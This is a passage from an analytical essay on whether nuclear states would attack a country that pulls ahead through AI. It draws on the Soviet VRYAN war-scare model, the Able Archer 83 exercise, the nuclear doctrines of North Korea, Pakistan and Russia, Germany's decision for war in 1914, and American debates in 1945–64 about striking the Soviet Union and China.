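The same files give some reason to doubt how well the model worked. They describe unresolved software problems, and Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, warned that Soviet computer projects might never be put into practice. But Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, described a large computer model that assigned numbers and weights to military, economic and psychological factors. He placed it in the defence ministry, not the KGB. By 1988 American intelligence agencies considered their information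 on VRYAN incomplete but reliable.

### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, its annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise tested new procedures and simulated a move from normal readiness to a general alert. Some American aircraft also practised with dummy warheads.

Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. They suspended almost all flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. American intelligence released in 2021 indicates that one Soviet air commander in Eastern Europe ordered preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. American officers noticed part of the alert but did not raise their own forces' readiness. The board thought the officers had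 decided correctly but by instinct, because nobody had told them what the Soviet activity might mean. The alert ended by 11 November.

American intelligence agencies concluded in a May 1984 estimate that Soviet talk of war was mainly propaganda, meant to turn Western opinion against Reagan's policies and the new missiles in Europe. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the estimate, later said the Soviets had been "just rattling their pots and pans".

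The board disagreed, pointing out that the Soviets had taken many of their precautions in secret and that some were costly. In 1984, for example, the Politburo kept army trucks and soldiers from helping with the harvest for the first time since 1968, the year the Soviets invaded Czechoslovakia. Propaganda is a poor explanation for such measures. The board had little doubt that Able Archer had worried the Soviets, but found it hard to judge how much.

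Others went further. Kaplan (2021) wrote in *Apocalypse Averted* that top Soviet leaders had thought the exercise was real and that the two countries had come closer to nuclear war than historians knew. War on the Rocks (2021) quotes the writer Steve Blank, who blamed computer models for bringing the superpowers close to an accidental war.

The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that the 1983 war scare is a myth. He traces most of it to Gordievsky's recollections, and notes that historians who use the archives of former Warsaw Pact states reach much calmer conclusions than those who use only Western ones. He describes RYAN in 1983 as "little more than a fledgling research and development project". An East German record of talks with the head of KGB foreign intelligence, written up on 7 November, the day Able Archer began, supports him. The KGB official said that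 there were still no central decisions on how to detect a surprise attack.

Miles also notes that Soviet officials' memoirs do not mention Able Archer. Nate Jones explains in *The 1983 War Scare* (2013) that the Soviets knew the exercise as part of a larger series called Autumn Forge, so the omission is weaker evidence than it looks. Marshal Akhromeev did not remember Able Archer when an interviewer asked about it, but he named Autumn Forge among the most dangerous exercises. In 1984 Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were just making propaganda, and Jones thinks both were true.

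There is good evidence of a general fear of war and a serious alert among air units. There is much less evidence that the Kremlin expected an attack that week, and none that the VRYAN score contributed to the alert.

### Whether leaders would have acted on the score

The best reason to take the threshold seriously is who would have received the score. Almost all the top Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, and the board suspected that a computer's apparent precision appealed to them. Soviet doctrine favoured striking first if a NATO nuclear attack seemed imminent. Probably no more than three people could authorise a launch, and one of them, Andropov, was gravely ill in November 1983.

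But Andropov's own view of the Americans suggests restraint. In 1981 he told Erich Mielke, the East German security minister, that the Americans were preparing for war but were unwilling to start one. "They are not building factories and palaces in order to destroy them," he said, in a record that Miles quotes. He thought they wanted enough military superiority to checkmate the Soviet Union without fighting. This is close to what a nuclear rival might fear from an AI leader, and there is no record of Andropov proposing a nuclear attack to prevent it. He added that he might be wrong, which may be why he launched RYAN the same year to guard against an attack he thought unlikely.

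Soviet fear also did not follow the score. In 1984 the Soviet Union scored 45, well below the level the KGB considered safe, yet by that autumn the leadership was becoming less afraid. The attack it had worried about for more than two years had not come, and it agreed to resume arms talks. When the acting head of the London station raised RYAN with a senior colleague in Moscow in January 1985, the colleague replied only with a swear word. The KGB kept enlarging the operation, and monthly reports continued until 1989, but this looks more like bureaucratic habit than alarm. Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, called RYAN "window dressing".

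The Soviet Union may even have crossed the line without anything happening. If the score had fallen in proportion to relative output, it would have reached about 38 by 1990 on Maddison's estimates, or about 42 on the CIA's. Nobody has published a score for those years, and changes in the military part of the index could have raised or lowered it. Gorbachev was by then giving up Soviet positions abroad, so a score of 38 would hardly have led him to attack.

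Soviet leaders responded to their weakness by making their weapons harder to destroy. By the mid-1980s, submarines on duty could launch within 20 minutes, compared with four hours before 1980. The board expected mobile, highly survivable weapons to grow from 25 per cent of the strategic arsenal in 1979 to 75 per cent by the late 1990s. If a nuclear rival could still afford such measures, they would be a much safer response to an AI leader's growth than attacking.

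### A threshold that Washington didn't know about

American intelligence learned of the model only in the spring of 1987, three years after the Soviet score was 45. A 1988 estimate accepted the information but put it in a tightly restricted annex. A more widely read estimate that December still repeated the old doubts. So when the score was closest to causing alarm, no American official could have deliberately kept it above 40.

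The threshold of 40 could not deter the United States because it was secret. To make it a deterrent, Soviet leaders would have had to tell the Americans where the threshold was and what would happen if they pushed the Soviet score below it. But announcing a plan to attack first would have warned the Americans to prepare, or to attack even sooner. Secrecy also kept 40 from becoming a focal point, even though it is a round number. Even if Washington had known about the threshold, it could not have calculated the score without the 40,000 weighted elements.

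Rapid growth would make a hidden line even more dangerous. If one country's strength doubled every year while its rival's stood still, the rival's score would fall from 60 to 40 in seven months. A government receiving monthly reports would see about seven between "safe" and "dangerously inferior". The leader might cross the line before its spies learned that the line existed.

Washington could have eased the fear behind the index without knowing the number. A week after Able Archer, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of an attack that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended one. The board later recommended that intelligence agencies estimate both how likely a fear was to be real and how much harm would follow from wrongly dismissing it. By that test, Soviet fears deserved attention even if they were probably propaganda, because changing a military exercise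 is easy and ignoring a real fear could start a war. An AI leader that applied the same test to its rivals' fears would find some precautions just as easy, such as keeping its machines away from their submarines. Slowing its own growth would be a much greater sacrifice, so it would want much better evidence that the danger was real.

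## North Korea, Pakistan and Russia today

Unlike the KGB, which kept its danger threshold secret, North Korea and Russia publish the conditions under which they might use nuclear weapons, and a Pakistani general has described his country's conditions to foreign visitors. All three states already have far larger rivals. Their statements are therefore evidence of whether any of them treats a rival's size as a reason for nuclear war, and their behaviour is evidence of how much a nuclear state can still do once others have outgrown it.

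### How far behind they are

North Korea publishes no national accounts, so South Korea's central bank estimates them, valuing North Korean goods at South Korean prices. The table combines the bank's estimate for 2024 with World Bank figures for the other countries, all at market exchange rates.

| Nuclear state | Rival | Rival's economy is larger by |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | South Korea | 58 times |
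| North Korea | South Korea and the United States | about 950 times |
| Pakistan | India | 10 times |
| Russia | United States | 13 times |
| Russia | All of NATO | about 25 times |

Winter-Levy is therefore about right that the United States and South Korea together produce a thousand times as much as North Korea. They account for 99.9 per cent of the three countries' combined output, so North Korea is already as far behind them as the rest of the world ends up behind the leader in Davidson's model.

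The American economy is only about four times as large as Russia's when measured by purchasing power, a smaller gap than at market exchange rates. Purchasing power is the better measure of how many soldiers and shells Russia can pay for, while market exchange rates better indicate how many foreign chips it can buy. India's economy is about ten times as large as Pakistan's on either measure.

### What they say would justify nuclear use

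North Korea's parliament passed a law on nuclear weapons in September 2022. According to CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, an analysis from a Washington research institute, the law lists five conditions for using them:

1. an attack with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction
2. an attack of any kind on the leadership or the nuclear command
3. a lethal military attack on important strategic targets
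4. an operational need to stop a war from expanding and to seize the initiative
5. a situation that causes a catastrophic crisis for the existence of the state and the safety of the people

In the first three cases, the law lets North Korea strike if it thinks the attack is imminent. It also orders a strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers Kim Jong Un's control of the weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. North Korea's revised constitution, which South Korea released in May 2026, also lets Kim delegate the authority to launch. According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), this is most likely a public statement of plans that have existed for years.

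Only the fifth condition could cover the effects of a rival's growth. Jun Bong-geun, of South Korea's diplomatic academy, concludes in APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* that North Korea might use nuclear weapons to save its regime even in a crisis with internal political or economic causes. South Korean prosperity could help cause such a crisis, for instance by making North Koreans less willing to tolerate their government. But the crisis in North Korea, not South Korea's growth, would trigger the use of nuclear weapons, and bombing Seoul would do nothing to end that crisis.

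The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) sets out when Russia may use nuclear weapons. Russia may do so if it has reliable evidence of a ballistic missile launch against it or its allies, or of a massive air attack crossing its border. It may also do so if an enemy uses weapons of mass destruction, damages infrastructure that Russia's nuclear forces need in order to respond, or commits conventional aggression that critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus. The previous version, from 2020, required a conventional attack to threaten "the very existence of the state", as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* points out.

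The same document has a longer list of dangers that the arsenal is supposed to deter but that don't by themselves justify using it. These include missile defences, anti-satellite weapons, strike systems in space, the expansion of alliances towards Russia's borders, and attempts to isolate part of Russia's territory by cutting its transport links. Neither list mentions a rival's economy, though several things a much larger economy could buy are listed.

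Pakistan has not published a document setting out when it would use nuclear weapons. The usual source is *Nuclear safety, nuclear stability and nuclear strategy in Pakistan* (Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini, 2002), a report by two Italian physicists on their meetings in Islamabad. General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the organisation in charge of the arsenal, told them that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons only if its existence as a state was at stake. He said India could put Pakistan's existence at stake in four ways: by conquering a large part of its territory, destroying a large part of its army or air force, strangling its economy, or destabilising it politically or creating large-scale internal subversion.

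The physicists asked whether these thresholds were too broad and too vague. Kidwai replied that there would be no nuclear war as long as both governments made rational decisions. His speech of May 2025, published as ISSI's *The Future of Deterrence and Emerging Challenges* (2025), gives some evidence that the thresholds are loose. He accused India of waging a "relentless war" through terrorist operations in two Pakistani provinces. This is close to his fourth threshold, but he didn't suggest that Pakistan should respond with nuclear weapons.

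None of the three states names a rival's growth as grounds for nuclear use. Kidwai came closest when he said in the same speech that Pakistan must not allow India to upset the strategic balance with new military technology. His remedy was to buy more Chinese fighters and missiles and to acquire cyber, electronic-warfare and space capabilities.

This silence is only moderate evidence that they would tolerate being outgrown. Governments write these statements partly to frighten people. The Polish analysis *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from PISM, describes the 2024 text as an attempt to discourage NATO states from supporting Ukraine, and argues that it didn't make nuclear use in that war more likely. A government might also leave out a rival's growth because nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over it.

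### Losing a river and being outgrown

Kidwai's third threshold is economic strangulation. The examples in the Italian physicists' report are a naval blockade and stopping the waters of the Indus. These are much narrower than the term itself, which might seem to cover an AI leader merely outgrowing a rival.

A 1960 treaty gives Pakistan the three western rivers of the Indus basin, which carry about 80 per cent of the basin's water, and gives India the three eastern ones. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, and the next day it put the treaty "in abeyance". According to *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance* (King's Global Affairs, 2026), the treaty doesn't contain that word and only allows the parties to modify or end it.

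Within a day, Pakistan's Press Information Department issued a statement saying that any attempt to stop or divert the country's water would be an "Act of War" and that Pakistan would respond with force "across the complete spectrum of National Power". The Wire, an Indian news site, read this as a pointed reference to nuclear weapons. A month later, after the two countries had fought for four days in May, Kidwai removed most of the doubt about that reading. He called the suspension a "life and death challenge", said Pakistan's possible responses ranged from dialogue to "the ultimate", and reminded India of his third threshold.

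India's economy grew by 6 or 7 per cent a year throughout this period. Each year's growth was equal to more than half of Pakistan's annual output, and Pakistan made no threats over it.

Pakistan has stronger reasons to threaten India over water than over economic growth, and they have little to do with money. More than 240 million people depend on the Indus system for their crops and drinking water, and many would lose their livelihoods, or worse, if it failed. Growth in India's software or steel industries doesn't reduce a Pakistani farmer's water supply. Pakistan would also know that India had closed the gates, and when, and could demand that India reopen them. Both sides can see whether a river is flowing, which gives the threat a focal point. A demand that India become poorer would have no such focal point, and no Indian government could comply with it quickly even if it wanted to.

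Pakistan has threatened to retaliate for losing the water, but so far it has lost very little. India still refuses to restore the treaty until Pakistan stops cross-border terrorism. IANS's *Indus Water Treaty Suspended Over Pakistan Terrorism* (2026) reports that India also rejects a recent arbitration award and defends a planned tunnel from the Chenab, one of the western rivers allotted to Pakistan, to the Beas, which is allotted to India. But India can use little more of the western rivers until it has built reservoirs, according to Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026). Large-scale storage or diversion is still years away, according to Vatsa's *India-Pakistan Water Row* (2026).

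The delay gives both governments time to negotiate, but a dam nearing completion would give Pakistan a visible deadline, much like the missile shield discussed earlier.

The dispute also shows how growth could give a state the power to strangle its neighbour. A richer India could build the dams sooner, and an AI leader with robot labour could build them in months. The neighbour has to guess whether the state will use that power. India could keep growing without alarming Pakistan much if it left the rivers alone.

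Trade restrictions are harder to classify. Refusing to sell AI chips to a rival withholds something it never had, whereas a blockade cuts off what it already buys from others. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since 2006, and from 2017 they banned most of its exports. It called the December 2017 sanctions an act of war but didn't go to war. Kim later said he would keep his weapons even through 100 years of sanctions, according to Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*. If a poor nuclear state can endure that, it could probably endure being refused AI chips, at least while China still sold it food and fuel.

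### What economic superiority has bought

The argument for outgrowing a nuclear rival concludes that the rival will end up powerless. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt this because economic superiority has brought so little influence over nuclear states on matters those states care about. In their interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy called the record of using sanctions, cyber operations and information campaigns to coerce such states "extremely mixed, to put it very generously".

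The United States has pressed North Korea to disarm for more than thirty years, and North Korea has responded by building a larger arsenal. In February 2026 Kim Jong Un urged Washington to stop making disarmament a condition for talks, and in March he vowed to make the country's nuclear status irreversible (Michigan Public, *Kim vows to 'irreversibly' cement North Korea's nuclear status*, 2026). The Institute for the Study of War expects further pressure to be futile (*North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture*, 2026). Russia likewise kept fighting in Ukraine through years of Western sanctions, and NATO, with 25 times Russia's economic output, sent weapons to Ukraine but no armies.

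Pakistan fits Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument less well. Until September 2001 it supported the Taliban government in Afghanistan, which it valued as a friendly neighbour on its western border. Then the United States demanded its help against the Taliban, and Pakistan dropped its official support and cooperated, even though it already had nuclear weapons. *Islamabad's Nuclear Posture* (2019) calls this a "forced reorientation" of Pakistan's foreign and defence policies.

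Pakistan may not have cared enough about the Taliban to run a nuclear risk for them. But the claim is hard to test if an issue counts as vital only when a nuclear state refuses to give in on it. The claim is more useful as a prediction about a few things that nearly every government regards as vital, such as its own survival, its territory and its nuclear weapons. None of the three countries has given in to a richer state on those.

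Winter-Levy also points out that the United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite its technological dominance. Neither opponent had nuclear weapons, so these defeats suggest that rich states often fail to control poor ones for other reasons, such as their opponents' greater willingness to suffer. Nuclear weapons seem to matter more for whether the rich state invades. American forces drove the Taliban from power within weeks in 2001 and overthrew Iraq's government in 2003, but nobody has invaded North Korea since its first nuclear test.

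Pakistan's nuclear weapons did not stop India from bombing Pakistani territory in 2019 and again, on a larger scale, in 2025. Kidwai argues that they did keep India from launching the ground invasion its army had long prepared for. He is not a neutral source, since he also claims Pakistan won a crushing victory in the air, but Indian troops did stay on their own side of the border.

All of this depends on whether the weapons would get through, which a very large economy could eventually affect. Winter-Levy mentions American discussions of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on defences that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, though certainly not Russia's. That is $175 billion a year, about 0.6 per cent of American output and more than five times North Korea's whole economy. If AI made the American economy ten times larger and the price stayed the same, the defences would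 cost 0.06 per cent of output. North Korea could still smuggle in a bomb or threaten Seoul with artillery, but its ability to resist is safe only while its rivals find such defences too expensive or too unreliable.

### If the leader wants nothing from them

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument is about coercing nuclear states. An AI leader that wants nothing from its rivals can ignore a veto that applies only inside their borders.

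In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Anton Leicht describes something close to this outcome for countries that have no leading AI companies. He writes that they could go on getting richer and healthier, but what they sell would buy "an ever-shrinking slice of the ever-growing global economy". Countries with the best AI would do extraordinary things, and the others "wouldn't get a say". They would have little to bargain with because they would have little to offer the leaders. Leicht is writing mainly about middle powers such as Japan and the countries of Europe, and he expects them to end up subject to the wishes of the powerful. A secure nuclear arsenal would protect a country from being coerced, but it wouldn't make anyone want to buy the country's goods.

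North Korea's example partly supports the idea that a country with an AI lead could outgrow nuclear rivals instead of coercing them. North Korea has no say in how the world trades, which technologies others develop or who builds on the Moon. Its weapons did not stop neighboring South Korea from becoming one of the world's richest countries.

The United States has always wanted something from North Korea. The Obama administration came closest to wanting nothing, with a policy called strategic patience, under which it kept up sanctions and waited for North Korea to change course. North Korea carried out four nuclear tests during Obama's presidency, and in 2017 it tested missiles that could probably reach the American mainland. A leading country has to care about a state that can destroy its cities, even if it wants nothing else from that state.

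These states have also used nuclear weapons, or the knowledge of how to make them, to get things from others:

- *Sales.* The network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan supplied nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. North Korea helped Syria to build a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. It has since promised in its 2022 law not to share its weapons or technology.
- *Aid.* In 1994 North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for American fuel oil and a promise of two reactors.
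- *Attention.* Kidwai says that Pakistan's arsenal "shakes and spurs the international community into timely action" whenever war with India threatens. In this way a much weaker state can bring in outsiders to restrain a stronger one.

An outgrown nuclear state can still matter even if its share of the world's wealth is negligible. A richer leader could more easily afford aid, and might pay its rivals not to cause trouble. Nuclear sales would be harder to ignore, because even one buyer could become a new nuclear state.

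Russia has much more influence than North Korea. It invaded a neighbour of about 40 million people and used its arsenal to discourage NATO from joining the fight. Its oil, army and large population also contribute to its influence, so how much it has at a 13-fold economic disadvantage is weak evidence of how much would remain at a thousandfold one.

### Who pays for the weak

Comparing each state only with its rival leaves out the countries that support it. India's economy is ten times the size of Pakistan's, but Pakistan gets its best fighters and missiles from China, whose economy is nearly five times the size of India's. In May 2025 Pakistani pilots used this equipment to shoot down Indian aircraft. Kidwai says they shot down six, while India has admitted losses but disputes that number. Without Chinese help, India's tenfold economic advantage would probably have mattered much more.

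China accounts for well over 90% of North Korea's recorded trade. North Korea has tried to depend less on China by helping Russia. Starting in late 2024, it sent more than 10,000 soldiers to fight against Ukraine.

Patrons don't get obedience from nuclear states either. China could not stop any of North Korea's six nuclear tests, though it voted for UN sanctions after each one. It could probably bring down the North Korean economy by closing the border, but then it would have a collapsing nuclear state next door. This supports Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument, because even the one country with that much economic power over North Korea has had trouble changing the North's nuclear policy.

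Pakistan's dependence on China would matter more if the United States led in AI and outgrew China as well. Chinese fighters would also be obsolete, and Pakistan could not make up for that by itself. China might also abandon a client in exchange for access to American technology. If China were the AI leader, Pakistan and North Korea might do rather well, while India would be the nuclear state falling behind.

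### Decades to get used to it

None of these states has had a rival that grew nearly as fast as AI might make possible. North Korea was economically ahead of the South until the end of the 1960s, according to NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute. If the two were level in 1970, the gap has doubled about every nine years since. If the American economy doubled every year while Russia's did not grow, it would be 950 times as large as Russia's in a little over six years.

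North Korea had time to adjust after South Korea outgrew it. It first tested a nuclear weapon, its best protection, in 2006, when South Korea's economy was already more than 30 times the size of its own. It could do so because the technology was sixty years old and still worked against a much richer opponent. A state that fell behind in six years would have to rely mostly on the weapons it already had, while its rival's defences might improve every few months.

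North Korea went through one of its most violent periods while it was losing its lead over the South. According to NIDS, the North turned to a hard-line military policy as the South grew more stable and strengthened its ties with the United States and Japan. In January 1968 it sent commandos to Seoul to kill the South Korean president. The North had no nuclear weapons then, and it probably had other motives besides economic decline. But its later acceptance of a 58-fold gap may be a poor guide to how a government behaves while the gap is opening.

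## Germany in 1914 and the United States after 1945

The Soviet Union, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all fell far behind a rival without starting a war over it. The major counterexample is Germany, which went to war in 1914 partly because its leaders expected Russia to be too strong for them by about 1917. After 1945, American officials twice discussed attacking a weaker country before it became dangerous, first the Soviet Union and then China. Both times the president decided against it.

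### What Germany feared

Russia lost a war to Japan in 1905 and for some years was too weak to threaten central Europe. Then harvests improved, revenue rose, and the government spent much of the money on its army, as Stevenson (2016) describes in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*. In December 1913 Russia and its ally France agreed on new railways that would carry Russian divisions to the frontier up to 30 per cent faster by 1917–18. On 7 July 1914, nine days after the murder of the Austrian heir Franz Ferdinand, the Russian legislature gave final approval to the "Great Programme", a four-year expansion of the army.

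The railways mattered because Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. It planned to send most of its army against France first, while Russia was still assembling its troops, and faster Russian trains would ruin that plan. Russia had only 13 railway tracks to the frontier, compared with 32 for Germany and Austria-Hungary, and needed at least twice as long to get its army into place, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Railways (Russian Empire)* (2014).

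Germany couldn't match Russian numbers either, with 68 million people to Russia's roughly 170 million. In May 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told his Austrian counterpart that Germany could not compete with Russia in manpower and that waiting would reduce its chances. A few weeks later he told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would complete its armaments in two or three years and that he saw no alternative to a preventive war (Ferguson, in *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war*). He had already told the Kaiser in 1912, "I consider a war inevitable—the sooner, the better," according to German History in Documents and Images' *The War Council (December 1912)*. Around then, German newspapers began warning that Russia would attack in 1917 unless Germany attacked first, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2018).

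The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was more hesitant. Jarausch (2012) reports in *The Illusion of Limited War* that he rejected a preventive strike in early June 1914 because it would "topple several thrones". A month later he told his assistant, Kurt Riezler, that Germany's position would be untenable once Russia had finished its railways in Poland, and that the future belonged to Russia, "which grows and grows". He admitted in 1918 that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". The generals had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but would no longer be able to in two years.

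Russian growth frightened Berlin because it funded soldiers and railways, not because of Germany's share of world output. The banker Max Warburg and the shipping magnate Albert Ballin urged the Kaiser to be patient, arguing that Germany was growing stronger each year compared with its rivals. The historian Stephen Schuker, who recounts this in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), thinks later economic statistics support their view.

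### Whether fear of Russia caused the war

Dale Copeland, whose theory that declining powers start major wars came up earlier, goes furthest. In his contribution to the same debate, he argues that Germany alone among the great powers preferred a general war to peace in 1914. He ranks the outcomes as German leaders saw them, from best to worst:

1. a continental war with Austria's support
2. a local war in which Austria crushed Serbia
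3. a negotiated settlement
4. no change
5. a continental war without Austria

Copeland points out that German policy changed when the army was ready. In the Balkan crisis of 1912–13, Germany held Austria back, and Bethmann Hollweg warned Vienna that using force just then would be a huge error. Germany had not yet finished enlarging its army or widening the Kiel Canal for its newest battleships. In July 1914, when both projects were well advanced, Germany urged Austria on. On 1 August it declared war on Russia, although it would not be ready to attack there for weeks. Copeland thinks it did so to stop Austria and Russia from reaching a settlement. That same day, on hearing that France might stay neutral, Moltke said that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well. Copeland takes this to show that Moltke was afraid of peace, but Moltke may have been speaking sarcastically because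 his war plan was falling apart.

Marc Trachtenberg agrees that preventive thinking strongly influenced German policy, but he thinks Berlin at first hoped that Russia would stay out of a war between Austria and Serbia. He also points out that some French generals wanted to fight soon, while conditions were good. Schuker replies that those generals had no influence on French policy, whereas the army had a great deal of influence in Germany. Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte deny that Bethmann Hollweg was thinking about preventive war at all. Vasquez (2014) argues in *Was the First World War a preventive war?* that the label fits only if the preventive motive was the primary cause and any others were clearly secondary.

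Jarausch takes a middle position. He thinks Bethmann Hollweg ran a "calculated risk", hoping that a quick Austrian victory over Serbia would break up the alliance between Russia, France and Britain. Bethmann Hollweg was willing to accept a continental war because the generals promised him a good chance of winning, and he saw only British intervention as an unacceptable danger. On this reading, Germany was engaged in something like brinkmanship. This makes the case more relevant to nuclear states, because a government that would never choose a nuclear war might still take a similar gamble.

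In his letter to Bethmann Hollweg of 29 July, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (1914), Moltke urged the government to prepare for a two-front war that he thought would "annihilate for decades the civilisation of almost all Europe". In Powell's simplified model, a state that expects its chance of victory to fall by 25 percentage points should fight only if war would destroy less than a fifth of what is at stake. Moltke expected far more destruction and still wanted to go ahead, so the prospect of nuclear destruction may not deter a state in Germany's position.

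Still, he could imagine Germany surviving as a great power and perhaps winning, whereas a government that attacks a state with a secure second-strike capability can expect to lose its capital within the hour.

Germany also had the alternative of spending more on its armed forces. Niall Ferguson calculates that it was spending only 3.5 per cent of its national income on them on the eve of the war, and argues that it could have afforded more. The obstacles were political, so the military balance was getting worse partly because the German government could not raise the money to improve it.

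### The American debate about the Soviet Union

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and some people wanted it to act before that changed. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" America would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country could threaten it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. According to the historian Gentile, preventive war became widespread in American strategic thinking and influenced post-war planning, but leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful national ideal.

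The American monopoly on atomic bombs was of limited use. The United States had nine bombs in 1946 and only about fifty in 1948. In May 1949 a military committee reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, about four years earlier than the CIA had considered most likely.

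NSC-68, a secret strategy paper that officials gave President Truman in April 1950, estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by the middle of 1954, enough to do the United States serious damage in a surprise attack. NSC-68 considered striking first but advised against it, on the grounds that bombing would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender or keep it from dominating most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant.

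Some American officials argued publicly for preventive war. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech. Days later, Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week if ordered to. The Air Force suspended him, and Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

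The idea of preventive war came back under President Eisenhower. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, suggested provoking a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that this would violate the country's founding principles. Eisenhower asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government. By the end of the year his official security policy ruled out both preventive war and acts intended to provoke war.

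By then the United States had well over a thousand nuclear weapons and could have destroyed the Soviet Union far more thoroughly than in 1946. But the number of American and European cities that might be destroyed in return also grew each year. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) finds that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war believed that he could dominate such a war or that it would be safe to try.

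### The American study of striking China

President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb more than most of his advisers did. In the spring of 1963 the Joint Chiefs gave the defence secretary a list of ways to stop China's nuclear programme. The list included sabotage, a naval blockade, raids by Chinese Nationalists from Taiwan, conventional bombing and a strike with a tactical nuclear weapon. That July, Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator at the test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested, although he was quarrelling bitterly with China.

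The case against an attack came largely from Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department. He argued that for years China's arsenal would be small and easy to destroy, so its leaders would be very unlikely to use it unless attacked first. An American strike might miss important sites, would only delay the programme, and could bring Chinese retaliation against Taiwan or other American allies.

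President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers met on 15 September 1964, while he was campaigning as the cautious candidate. They agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, but left open a strike if war broke out for some other reason. They also wanted to sound out Moscow again. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, who took a Chinese bomb for granted.

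China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, though in August American intelligence had thought a test unlikely before the end of the year. The bomb also used enriched uranium instead of the plutonium that analysts had expected. A government planning to attack at the last moment could easily have waited too long.

### A date on the calendar

| State considering an attack | What it feared | Expected date | Decision |
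|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Faster Russian railways and a larger army | About 1917 | War in 1914 |
| United States | 200 Soviet atomic bombs | Mid-1954 | No attack |
| United States | First Chinese nuclear test | After 1964 | No attack |

In all three cases officials worried about a specific military capability that they expected at a particular time. The size of the other country's economy was neither enough to provoke a debate about preventive war nor necessary for one. The Soviet economy grew quickly in the 1950s, but the American advocates of preventive war talked about bombs and bombers, not steel output. China in 1964 was very poor and had just come through one of the worst famines in history, yet the United States studied how to bomb it.

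This supports the idea that a country could outgrow its nuclear rivals without provoking them, as long as its growth doesn't produce weapons that threaten them. That condition is hard to meet. Russia used the money from good harvests to build up its army divisions and railways within a few years, and an AI leader could convert its output into weapons much faster.

The American cases also differ from the case that matters most here, a nuclear rival attacking an AI leader. The United States was considering an attack on a country that was still weaker, while the rival would be attacking one that was already stronger and had nuclear weapons. The rival would have even less hope of a useful victory than the United States had in 1954.

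Fear of decline is also more dangerous in a state where the armed forces dominate foreign policy or one ruler can decide alone. Moltke pressed his case on a chancellor who, by Riezler's account, had no talent for dealing with the military. American presidents heard similar advice and rejected it, and the Air Force suspended a general for repeating it in public.

### How declining powers usually behave

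Three cases are too few to show how often decline leads to war. In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), the political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent ranked the great powers by economic output and found 18 cases since 1870 in which one dropped at least one place and stayed there for five years or more. In at least 11 of those cases (61 per cent), and perhaps as many as 15 (83 per cent), the declining state *retrenched*, meaning that it cut military spending, gave up commitments abroad or relied more on allies. Six of the 15 possible retrenchers later regained their former rank, while none of the states that refused to retrench did.

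MacDonald and Parent also found that states in faster decline tended to retrench more. This is surprising if rapid shifts in power cause preventive wars. Perhaps the government of a quickly declining state has less to spend and can't pretend for long that nothing is wrong. The Soviet retreat under Gorbachev fits this pattern well.

The sample is small, though, and the difference between 11 and 15 shows how much depends on judgement. The percentages also don't measure the odds of peace, because a state could retrench and still fight, or do neither. Most of the states that slipped a place remained great powers and could hope to recover, whereas a nuclear rival heading for 1 per cent of world output could not expect to recover by cutting its army. A ranking by output also can't capture a fear like Moltke's, which was about how many Russian soldiers would reach the frontier three years later.

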